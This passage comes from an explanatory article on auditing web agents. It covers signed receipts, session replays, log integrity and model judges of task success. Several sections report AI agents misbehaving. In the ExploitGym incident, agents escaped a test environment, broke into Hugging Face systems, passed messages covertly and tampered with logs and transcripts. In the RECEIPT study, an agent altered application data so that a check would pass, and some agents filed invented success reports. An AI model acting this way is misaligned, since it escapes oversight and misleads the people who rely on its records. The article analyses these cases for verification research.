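Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. The best alternative he tried, a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the response, detected 68% and raised false alarms on 10%. Checking receipts added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

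The overall figure doesn't match the table. The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be their average, which is about 87%. The paper's rates for the four languages do average 91%, but the two breakdowns cover the same responses and should agree. The system also missed 5.8% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because Basu describes this check as deterministic. An invented call has no receipt, so the check should catch every one. The system probably still has a large advantage over the alternatives, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

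The results also don't show how often agents make such errors in real use, because Basu inserted the errors himself. He acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. The system also depends on the model to supply accurate tags. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open models, and a dishonest model could label an inference as a direct observation.

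#### What a receipt would add to the login and cancellation cases

The final report from the login run would probably have passed NABAOS's checks, because the page did contain the "Login" link on which the model based its inference. NABAOS doesn't check whether an inference is valid, and Basu lists reasoning errors among the things it can't catch.

In the subscription case, receipts would reveal if an agent claimed to have clicked "Cancel subscription" without requesting any click. But a broken harness would sign a receipt for a click that never happened, so receipts would not reveal that failure. They also would not show whether the site had accepted a real click.

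Receipts of this kind aren't possible when an outside service carries out a long web task and returns only the result, because the operator's software doesn't see the individual tool calls. Basu's alternative is to check the result afterwards, for instance by fetching every web address the agent cites and repeating its calculations. This works for public pages, but the checker would need to be signed in as the customer to see her account page.

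#### Can the customer rely on the signature?

The receipts use an HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), a value computed from the data and a secret key. Unlike the digital signatures in the first section, an HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is fine for Basu's purpose of stopping a model from inventing tool calls. It is little use to the customer, because she can't check a receipt without the key, and the operator who holds the key could have forged the receipt.

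The signature formula Basu gives also leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although he writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone could change the count from "3" to "5" and the signature would still match. A reviewer could catch the change only if the operator had kept the tool's full output. The reviewer could then check that output against its hash and count the results again.

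The harness produces one receipt per call, but the receipt IDs are not sequential, so deleting a receipt leaves no visible gap. A hash-chained log would make a deletion easier to detect.

### Who can write to the log?

The table in the first section lists the operator as the party that can change most of the records. The agent can also change the text log if its tools can reach the place where the log is stored.

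An agent that can only click and type in a browser on a remote server normally cannot open the operator's log files. But a coding assistant that also controls a browser may be able to edit its own log if it runs on the customer's laptop and has permission to change files in the folder where the log is stored.

If the harness copies page text into a plain-text log without marking where that text begins and ends, a line from a web page could look just like a harness entry. Storing each entry as structured data, with a separate field for the source, largely prevents this.

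An incident in July 2026 showed that agents' access to their logs is a practical concern. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents mostly ran commands rather than clicking on web pages, but their transcripts, like a browser agent's, contained requests, results and the model's reasoning.

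Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had no such check.

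Agents could edit or delete some log files inside the containers where they worked, and they commonly did. These changes did not affect the transcripts the researchers read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. Many agents inferred that the files they could change were probably not the records the researchers would use.

Even so, agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that a command was misreported. A hash computed afterwards would still match, because it shows only whether a transcript has changed since it was hashed, not whether it is accurate. Receipts like Basu's have the same weakness, and help only if the agent can't reach either the signing key or the software that fills in the receipt.

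### What investigators recovered after the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack without OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis of the "full attacker action log", which contained more than 17,000 events. Its later technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is worded more cautiously. According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". The accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), gives the exact number as 17,613.

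Most of this evidence came from a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that belonged to neither company. A customer of another infrastructure provider had set it up, and the agents had taken it over as a base for the attack. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox, matched them to commands and compared them with its own server logs. It could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material the agents had sent.

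The rest of the sandbox's logs are therefore missing from the reconstruction. The summary that Schneier quotes does not list them or estimate how many there were. For the first part of the attack, in which agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's published account. So 17,613 counts only the actions in the surviving logs that Hugging Face obtained. The agents could have taken considerably more.

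#### What the outside researchers received

Wijk and colleagues had far better access. OpenAI originally invited them for two days and then asked them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the agents' message board | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Uncertain how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity |
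| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Some transcripts lacked short stretches or ended early |

The message board was a shared store of software packages where agents had found a way to leave messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The researchers used it to test whether the transcripts were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. In the final set, they found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six they found the agent but not the action, and for the remaining one they found neither.

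From this they concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. But the method is good, and it depended on having two records made by different systems. The second visit's set was missing about 70% of the activity, and nobody could have discovered this from the transcripts alone, because each one looked much the same whether or not OpenAI had supplied the others.

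Container resets, rather than selection or tampering, caused some of the losses. A reset could erase the latest part of an agent's transcript, and the researchers estimate that resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance by running a command that printed the date. When they tested the method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the test over-represented stretches in which known times were close together. In the subscription dispute, where the cancellation came at 14:02 and the renewal at 14:09, estimates this good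 would usually put the two events in the right order. But estimation should not be necessary, because a harness can easily save the time of every action.

#### What they could not conclude

OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and the researchers saw no sign that it had. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems to confirm this. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI allowed them to print only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They add that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

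The altered commands that investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none, but they could not rule them out, because a more careful alteration would be harder to see. They also could not rule out that an agent had edited a transcript after the fact, or had changed entries on the message board before OpenAI copied it.

There was also far too much text for the three researchers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on. The analysis agents produced over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they write that they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

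#### How many agents, and why?

The two investigations differ on how many agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", as if there were only one, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 participants. Hugging Face could see activity on its servers and on the sandbox, but the logged commands didn't show how many separate agents had issued them. A website would have the same difficulty if several browser agents used one customer's account.

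They also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attack was meant to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The analysis model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30.

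The researchers had no time to check those classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. I still think their explanation is more likely than Hugging Face's, because an agent's reasoning is better evidence of its purpose than a list of its commands. But that reasoning is the model's own account, summarised by another model, and Hugging Face was probably right about a substantial minority of the agents.

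## Does a replayed session show what happened?

It depends on which kind of replay it is, because people use the word for three quite different things:

- a video, made by saving images of the browser window during the run
- a reconstruction, in which software rebuilds the pages from saved content and a list of changes
- a re-run, in which software performs the recorded actions again on the website.

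Viewers can easily mistake a reconstructed session for a screen recording. In *What is rrweb?*, a developer writing as slyracoon23 (2025) describes his surprise at learning that session replays from PostHog, an analytics service, look like recordings of a visitor's screen but involve no screen capture. His article also covers scripts that turn such a reconstruction into a video file. If the company behind the agent sends a video to the customer in the subscription dispute, she can't tell from the file format whether it is a recording of the agent's browser or a reconstruction.

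### Video

Browser-control software makes a video by capturing the visible page many times a second and joining the frames, so a warning has little time to appear and vanish unseen. Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari, currently capture up to 25 frames a second, or one every 40 milliseconds, according to Playwright's *Release notes*. A video still misses what a single screenshot misses, such as text below the edge of the window.

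Playwright can add a drawn mouse pointer to the video, along with a highlight around the element and a caption naming the action. Since version 1.64, the drawn pointer has moved between actions along a "natural, eased path". Its stops correspond to real actions, but Playwright adds the movement between them for appearance.

The timing of the recording matters more. Playwright 1.59, which TestDino's *Playwright 1.59 Release Guide* dates to 1 April 2026, introduced "agentic video receipts". The agent finishes its task first, then records a walkthrough with chapter titles for a human reviewer. In Playwright's example, the agent enters a discount code at a shop's checkout, the script checks that the page displays 20%, and a title reading "Done" appears. The script would stop at the check if the discount were missing, but an agent that writes its own script could leave the check out. Developer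 Simon Willison's command for making demo videos similarly performs the steps listed in a storyboard file and films them.

Repeating a task on camera is good evidence that a newly built checkout page works, but much weaker evidence of what happened on one earlier occasion. A walkthrough filmed after an agent cancelled a subscription could show the account page with the status "cancelled", but not which button ended the subscription or whether the first attempt produced an error.

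The agent may also control when recording starts. Playwright's tools for agents include commands to start and stop a trace, so an agent could leave out its failed attempts without intending to deceive. An operator who wants a complete record should have the harness start recording before the model's first action.

### Reconstruction

The open-source library rrweb, short for "record and replay the web", is a common way to make a reconstruction. It works roughly as follows:

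1. A script inside the page saves a full snapshot of the DOM.
2. The script then saves each change to the DOM and each input event, such as a click, with its time.
3. Code supplied by whoever installed rrweb stores these events.
4. A player rebuilds the snapshot and applies the changes in order, at the recorded times.

The player reproduces the effects of the page's scripts without running them, as rrweb's maintainer explains in *How does session replay work*. The words "Your subscription has been cancelled" would appear because rrweb saved them, and nothing would be cancelled again. The player doesn't need to repeat the click either, but it can add an animation where the click took place.

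Websites usually install rrweb themselves, so the streaming site may have its own replay of the session, which the agent's operator did not write and cannot change. Such a replay could also help show whether an agent or a person was acting. Fullstory (2026), a commercial recorder, can now capture form submissions that an AI agent makes through WebMCP, an experimental browser interface through which pages offer tools to agents. But an agent that clicks the ordinary button doesn't use WebMCP and might look like any other visitor.

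#### What the recorder leaves out

The guide to rrweb lists defaults that leave a good deal out of the recording.

| Content | Default treatment | Effect on the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Masked | Asterisks in place of the characters |
| Images | Content not saved | The picture may have changed or disappeared by the time of the replay |
| Canvas, an area that a script draws on | Not recorded | Drawn content is missing |
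| Frames embedded from another website | Not recorded | Anything inside them is missing, possibly including a payment form |
| Elements that the installer has marked as blocked | Not recorded | A placeholder of the same size |
| Changes before the page finishes loading | Not recorded | The replay starts late |

Other recorders have similar gaps. Vitest's *Trace view* doesn't save images or canvas pixels by default. Until April 2026, Cypress Test Replay normally showed a striped placeholder where a canvas had been, so reviewers could at least see that something was missing (Shehane, 2026, *Cypress Test Replay now captures canvas elements by default*).

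Masking can remove the words in dispute. Sentry, another commercial recorder, masks all text by default, so a reviewer could see that the agent reached a final page but not whether the page confirmed the cancellation. rrweb also lets the installer supply a function for masking text, and that function can return any text, not just asterisks. It could replace "pending" with "cancelled" as the recorder saves the page. To check a replay properly, a reviewer therefore needs the recorder's settings and code as well as the saved events.

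Events can also get lost before they are stored. The sample code in rrweb's guide holds them in the page's memory and uploads them every ten seconds. If a click on "Cancel subscription" loaded a new page seven seconds after the last upload, the recording would lose those seven seconds, including the click. The sample also clears its list of events without checking that the upload succeeded. A commercial recorder would presumably do better, but a reviewer can't assume so from a smooth replay.

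Files fetched after the session can cause subtler errors. rrweb tries to save a page's stylesheets with the events, but the player may have to load some from the web. Stylesheets control which text is visible, so if one has changed since the session, the replay may display a warning that the agent's browser hid, or hide one that the browser displayed.

#### Playwright's traces

In a September 2024 note in Playwright's *Commit Graph*, the developers called the trace viewer's DOM snapshots "best-effort" and said they can't guarantee that the snapshots match what the browser showed. The change that included this note let reviewers display a screenshot instead.

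Playwright's trace viewer cannot always determine which file the original page used. If the browser requested a stylesheet twice, perhaps because a reload interrupted the first download, the viewer uses the later copy. A code comment in *fix(trace viewer): prefer latest resource with the same url* describes this choice as "most likely" correct. That is reasonable for debugging, but a reviewer in a billing dispute would want to know that the replay may use the wrong file.

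The dot that marks a click can be in the wrong place too. Playwright's *feat(trace-viewer): render iframe canvas in trace viewer* includes a warning for when the recorded position doesn't match the centre of the clicked element, with a difference between the recording and viewing operating systems given as the likely cause. If "Cancel subscription" and "Keep my plan" were next to each other, the reviewer should rely on the element named in the action log rather than the dot.

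A user called brybski reported that Playwright 1.59.1 displayed a page wrongly in the snapshots from before, during and after an action, while the film strip of screenshots above them looked right. One report doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a reason to include both snapshots and screenshots in a trace. Since version 1.63, Playwright has been able to save a screenshot and an accessibility tree for every action and show them side by side. Traces made before version 1.61 lack WebSocket requests, which some sites use to update a page without reloading it.

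### What web archives found

Public web archives rebuild pages from separately stored files, and the result can differ from any page that existed. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, compared the date of each archived page with the dates of its images and other parts. At most 17.9% of the pages were complete and made up of parts that had existed together. Readers saw only the main page's date, so they could mistake a picture saved months later for part of the original.

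*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) showed that outsiders could change what a reader saw in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine without breaking into the archive. This was possible partly because some archived pages still loaded material from the live web.

The Internet Archive has since dealt with some of this. In October 2017 it added a list showing when each part of a page was archived, and it now sends browsers a security policy that restricts material from outside the archive. But replays of the same page still vary. For *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues loaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days and hashed each page with its embedded files. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash.

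For browser agents, this suggests saving every stylesheet and image with the session and hashing the stored files rather than the replayed page. The replayed page's hash could change even if nobody had altered the record.

### Can a recording be "non-repudiable"?

Some vendors claim much more than Playwright's developers do. Samesurf's *The “Flight Recorder” for AI* (2026) promotes a cloud browser that documents each of an agent's actions as a "verifiable, non-repudiable event" and provides an "immutable" visual audit trail. "Non-repudiable" means that a party cannot credibly deny having done or signed something, and "immutable" means that nobody can change the record.

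Samesurf doesn't describe any signature, hash or third-party copy that would give the recording either property. In the same article, the company promises to keep no session data after the session ends, which is hard to reconcile with a recording that an auditor could watch a month later. Customers may be able to save the recordings elsewhere, but they could then edit their own copies.

A recording held by the operator still has some value. If it shows the agent failing to cancel, the operator can hardly dismiss it, because the operator made it and had reason to prefer one that showed success. If it shows success, the customer needs something to compare it with, such as the streaming site's log or a copy of the recording she received that day. Signing the recording would not rule out a session staged on an imitation site.

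### Running the actions again

In a re-run, software takes each action from the log, finds the matching element on the website and performs the action. Giving the agent the same task again is a different test, because the model may choose other actions.

Live websites make both difficult because pages change between runs, sites show different versions to different visitors, and login sessions expire, according to a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells web-agent software. The newsletter also says that Browser Use's hiring page lists deterministic re-running of agent workflows as an open problem. Element numbers that shift, as they did in the login run, add to the difficulty.

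The original run may also have changed what the re-run is meant to test. If the agent cancelled the subscription, the cancel button has probably gone and the re-run will fail. If it didn't, the re-run may cancel the subscription and destroy the evidence that it was still active. Repeating a payment could charge the customer twice. A reviewer could try the same clicks on a second account with the same plan, but success would show only that those clicks can cancel a subscription, not that they cancelled the customer's.

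#### Re-running in a fresh copy

A website's operator can avoid most of these problems by restoring a copy of the site to a known state. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) did this to check security findings from an AI agent. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searched open-source web applications for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets one person's input run as code in another person's browser.

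RECEIPT keeps only the steps that the agent submits and discards the rest of its search. It performs those steps in a fresh copy of the application under two separate identities, an outside attacker and an ordinary visitor. The visitor can perform only normal browser actions, such as clicking, filling in a field or scrolling. RECEIPT confirms the finding if the code then runs in the visitor's browser.

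For comparison, the researchers had the same agent check its own findings on 50 applications, and it reported 27 flaws. When they replayed the reports in a real browser, 10 were genuine. In most of the 17 false reports, the agent had seen text it had submitted come back in the page's source and assumed that the browser had run it. This is similar to treating a click on "Cancel subscription" as proof that the subscription was cancelled.

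Only four of the agent's 10 reports of real flaws replayed as written, and the other six needed manual repairs. A failed replay is therefore poor evidence that a report is false.

The researchers also added RECEIPT's checks one at a time on 27 of the applications.

| Check | Findings reported | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 |
| Browser confirms that the code ran | 111 | 10 |
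| The same, in a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 |
| The same, with limits on what the submitted steps can do | 32 | 14 |
| The same, with separate identities for attacker and visitor | 14 | 14 |

The number of cases jumped to 111 mostly because the agent changed the application's data or files directly to satisfy the check. The browser did run the code in all 111 cases, and an unaltered video would have shown it running. A recording can't establish why something happened on a page if the agent could change the data or files behind it.

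With all its checks, RECEIPT confirmed 30 findings on the 50 applications, and Lyu and colleagues judged all 30 to be genuine. They were evaluating their own system with one model, and a true error rate of nearly 10% could still produce no errors in 30 cases. The result is convincing enough to make the method worth adopting where someone can supply a fresh copy of the site. The streaming company could do that with a test account, but the customer and the agent's operator normally could not.

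### Tying the claim to the run

A replay can also mislead if it belongs to a different run. An operator might attach a genuine confirmation page from another customer's session to the report "I have cancelled your subscription", perhaps because of a filing error. The report and the page would each pass an integrity check if they were checked separately.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that would expose the mismatch. It covers the agent's exact claim, the passage cited in support, the version of the source and the ordered list of events that led to the claim. The value that ties them together is, in slightly simplified notation,

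D = SHA256(label ‖ E ‖ h ‖ p ‖ R ‖ M)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The label is fixed text that keeps these hashes separate from others. E is a hash of the events up to and including the answer, and h is a hash of the claim. The claim's position, p, is the event number, the field, and the first and last characters. R is a hash of the references to supporting passages, and M is a hash of details that identify the run and its sources. If someone moves a claim or a page from one run to another, D no longer matches.

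In tests, the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. A citation with a separate log detected about 18% of claims moved between runs, or 23% when both had the same run number. The joint receipt detected 99% of them.

People might use "replay" for two different checks. In the first, software reloads the saved files and recomputes the hashes without running the agent, which reportedly took 1.31 milliseconds. In the second, it runs the agent again under the same conditions and compares the hash of the new events with the old one, which reportedly took about 17 seconds. An old record can pass the first check even if the website has since changed completely.

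The re-runs used stored documents, though, so they didn't test pages that had changed in the meantime. In the basic test of 128 records, the claim was a copy of a document's title, which tests the bookkeeping well enough but provides little evidence about a live account page.

A receipt can also link a claim to a passage that doesn't support it. "I have cancelled your subscription" shares several words with "We have received your request to cancel your subscription", but the second sentence only confirms that the request arrived. Hu and colleagues therefore check support separately. On 384 claim-passage pairs, a simple word comparison accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter check for conflicting numbers, names, dates and meanings accepted 7%.

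Like Basu's receipts, these records are only as accurate as the harness that captures the events. They also use plain hashes, so they reveal an operator's later edits only if someone else kept the original hashes. Hu and colleagues leave the authenticity of the events to additional safeguards, such as a signed log, an authenticated source of events or hardware attestation.

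## How reliably can a reviewer judge from these records?

Even when the records are genuine, a reviewer still has to judge from them whether the agent did its task. Researchers have measured how often reviewers are right, mostly because developers need to score thousands of test runs and can't pay people to read them all. In favourable tests, a model that reads a web agent's records agrees with human reviewers on about 85% of runs. The human reviewers agree with each other on roughly 80–90%.

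### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose 100 customers ask an agent to cancel a subscription and it succeeds for 40 of them. A judge reads the records and reaches these verdicts:

| | Really cancelled | Not cancelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says "success" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Judge says "failure" | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

- **Precision** is the share of "success" verdicts that are correct: 35/50, or 70%.
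- **Recall** is the share of real successes that the judge recognises: 35/40, or 87.5%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of real failures that the judge passes: 15/60, or 25%.
- **Agreement** is the share of all verdicts that are correct: 80/100, or 80%.

Researchers often also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed half the runs at random would be right about 50% of the time here, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

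Precision matters most to a customer whose run the judge has passed. In this example, there is a 30% chance that she is still subscribed. But precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If the agent had succeeded for only 10 of the 100 customers, the same judge would pass about 9 real cancellations and 22 or 23 false ones, and its precision would fall to 28%.

### Expert labels and fixed rules

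AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, contains 1,302 runs in which agents built on four models attempted tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and needless repetition. The researchers compared 12 model judges with those labels. No judge exceeded 70% precision on success, which is the share of runs the judge marked successful that the experts had also labelled successful.

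They also tested the benchmarks' own rule-based checks, which look for a fixed sign of success such as a particular answer or web address. When these checks passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time (precision), but the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts had passed (recall). A check that looked for "Your subscription has been cancelled" would fail a successful run that ended with "Your plan ends on 3 November".

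Model judges that received both screenshots and accessibility trees did worse than those that received screenshots alone, perhaps because the extra text distracted them. But page text can hold the only proof of success, so it is probably better to select the relevant parts than to leave all of it out.

The expert labels are open to dispute too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot. The researchers call 8/30 a false positive rate, but it is the share of "success" labels that the expert rejected (one minus precision). With only 30 runs and one expert, the true share could be from about 14% to 44%.

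The mix of runs also makes judging look easier than it is. According to Rosset and colleagues, 707 of the 1,302 runs reached their step limit, and 663 of those failed. The agent stopped by itself in the other 595, and 312 of those succeeded. A judge could therefore agree with the experts 75% of the time without opening a screenshot, by passing every run that stopped by itself and failing the rest. The disputed cancellation belongs to the group that is harder to judge, because the agent stopped by itself and reported success.

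### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge that selects its evidence before deciding. For the cancellation, it would work like this:

1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as "the right account" and "the cancellation is confirmed".
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The confirmation page might get a 5 and a cookie banner a 1. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
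3. A model reads the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final report because, in the researchers' experience, such reports often contain invented claims. An older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark uses the report alongside the screenshots, and Xue and colleagues found that false claims in the report were a main reason this judge marked failed runs as successful. Another method uses only the last screenshot, so it misses whatever happened earlier.

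With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with human annotators on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. The advantage was greatest on long runs, some of which had more than 100 screenshots. But the annotators worked from the saved records too, as in the earlier study of Android apps, so the 85.7% does not measure agreement with the websites' own data.

WebJudge is also strict. Its precision rose to 82.0% on AgentRewardBench, but on one set of tasks WebJudge passed only 33.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, compared with 55.1% for the experts and 30.8% for the rule-based checks.

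#### What happened to the 90% claims

Some developers had reported success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager before Xue and colleagues collected 300 tasks on 136 live websites and had people judge six agents on them. Four agents each succeeded on 28–31% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3% and OpenAI's Operator on 61.3%. The success rates WebJudge gave the agents differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average, so using it instead of people would have led to much the same conclusion.

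Poor judging explains only part of the drop, because the new tasks were also harder. A simple program that searched Google and opened a result could solve 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of the new ones. Still, Browser Use, which relied on WebVoyager's judge for its early claim, has since conceded that the judge's default version "is not good".

### Does a judge stay accurate on new runs?

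WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of cases when its developers tested it. Rosset and colleagues tried it and WebJudge on 140 runs by a small Microsoft agent, and both did considerably worse than in their developers' tests. The table also includes the researchers' own judge, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Underlying model | Agreement with people | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
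|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 72% | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1% | 32% |

With a newer model, the two older judges became stricter but not much better overall. They passed far fewer failed runs but rejected far more successful ones, and WebJudge's total agreement fell. A judge that almost never passes a failed run may still reject many successful ones, so a reviewer needs both error rates to assess it.

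The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the task before it sees the run. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run twice, with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that they contradict. It also scores the agent's conduct separately from the result. If a site required a password that the customer had not supplied, and the agent stopped and reported this, the agent would get full marks for conduct but the task would count as failed. This would help the streaming customer, since an uncancelled subscription doesn't by itself show that the agent made a mistake.

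The 1% figure is probably too low, because the developers used the same 140 runs to refine their judge. On 106 other runs, the judge passed 8% of the failures, but the annotators had seen its verdicts before giving their final labels. Against the labels they gave before seeing the verdicts, it passed only 5% of the failures but rejected 62% of the successes, and kappa was 0.39. These results support the claim that the judge rarely passes a failure, but not the claim that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

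#### Human reviewers change their minds

Pairs of annotators agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of the runs before they saw the verifier's verdict. After seeing it, the annotators changed 34 individual judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

Some of these changes look like real corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS parcel shops because they sounded normal, then noticed that none of them appeared in the screenshots. In another run, the agent had set every filter correctly in a search for the cheapest suitable Porsche, but the results showed a cheaper one than it chose. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts would have helped separate real corrections from deference.

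Agreement can be higher when the question is well defined. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports that a model judge and human annotators agreed on 97% of 100 phone-agent runs when both used a detailed list of criteria. That figure can't be assumed to hold for browser agents, just as WebVoyager's 85.3% couldn't be assumed to hold for the Microsoft agent's runs.

### "Probably succeeded" or "shown to have succeeded"?

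A judge's verdict also depends on the rule it is given. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used saved AgentRewardBench runs in which two agents, one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, attempted the same 300 tasks. They gave model judges the same records under two rules. Under the *prediction* rule, the judge chose the more likely outcome when the record didn't settle whether the run had succeeded. Under the *certification* rule, the judge passed a run only if the record supported success.

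With a model called Astra as the judge, the prediction rule passed 26.67% of Claude's runs and 18.33% of Qwen's. The certification rule passed 14.50% of Claude's runs and 13.17% of Qwen's. Claude led by 8.33 percentage points under the prediction rule but only 1.33 under the certification rule.

| Judge and screenshots supplied | Claude's lead under prediction | Claude's lead under certification |
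|---|---|---|
| Astra, final screenshot | 8.33 | 1.33 |
| Astra, up to three screenshots | 7.00 | 3.33 |
| Sonnet 4.5, final screenshot | 6.00 | 4.83 |
| Sonnet 4.5, up to three screenshots | 7.17 | 3.83 |
| Kimi K2.5, final screenshot | 9.50 | 7.50 |

The lead shrank in all five settings, though the changes for Sonnet with one screenshot and for Kimi could be due to chance. Most of the decrease came from one judge with one screenshot.

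When the researchers let Astra answer "unresolved", it gave that answer for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. A yes-or-no judge has to count these runs as successes or failures, which hides that the record is inadequate. The more likely outcome may be good enough for a company estimating how many of its cancellations went through, but someone deciding one customer's claim needs to know whether the record is enough to decide it.

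Judges that can abstain seem to make fewer mistakes. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that inspects the phone or desktop itself instead of relying only on saved screenshots. On a set of Android tasks, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts were correct. A judge that had to decide every run from images was correct on 78.4%. The 82% were presumably the easier runs, so this comparison favors the inspecting judge. When the researchers counted every abstention as a "failure" verdict, its accuracy was still 90.5%. A browser judge could get some of the same benefit by opening the customer's account page, if she allowed it.

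#### The missing link in a record

Some disputed verdicts depended on one detail missing from the record. In a shopping task, the agents had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a grid. Qwen's agent clicked the second item in the first row, and Claude's clicked the correct one. The saved record didn't show where the clicked products were in the grid, so the prediction rule passed both agents and the certification rule passed neither. When Wang and colleagues added the saved layout, both rules passed only Claude's run.

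In a second case, more evidence removed a difference between the agents. The task was to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)", but the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Under the prediction rule, Astra judged that Qwen had bought the wrong product until the researchers added the shop page that connected the two names. A cancellation record could have the same defect if the customer asked to end her "family plan" but the confirmation used an internal product name.

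A judge may also trust the agent's explanation too much. According to Wang and colleagues, *Gaming the Judge* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing only an agent's stated reasoning can distort verdicts, even when its actions and observations stay the same.

#### Estimating the difference between two agents

Correcting each agent's score can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one test, Astra's scores were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude. These errors almost cancelled, so Claude's estimated lead over Qwen was only 0.67 points too high. After a statistical correction, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Both scores were more accurate than before, but Claude's estimated lead was now 6.89 points too high.

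Wang and colleagues instead recommend labelling both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks and using the judge to correct for an unlucky sample:

estimated lead = Y + β(Z − z)

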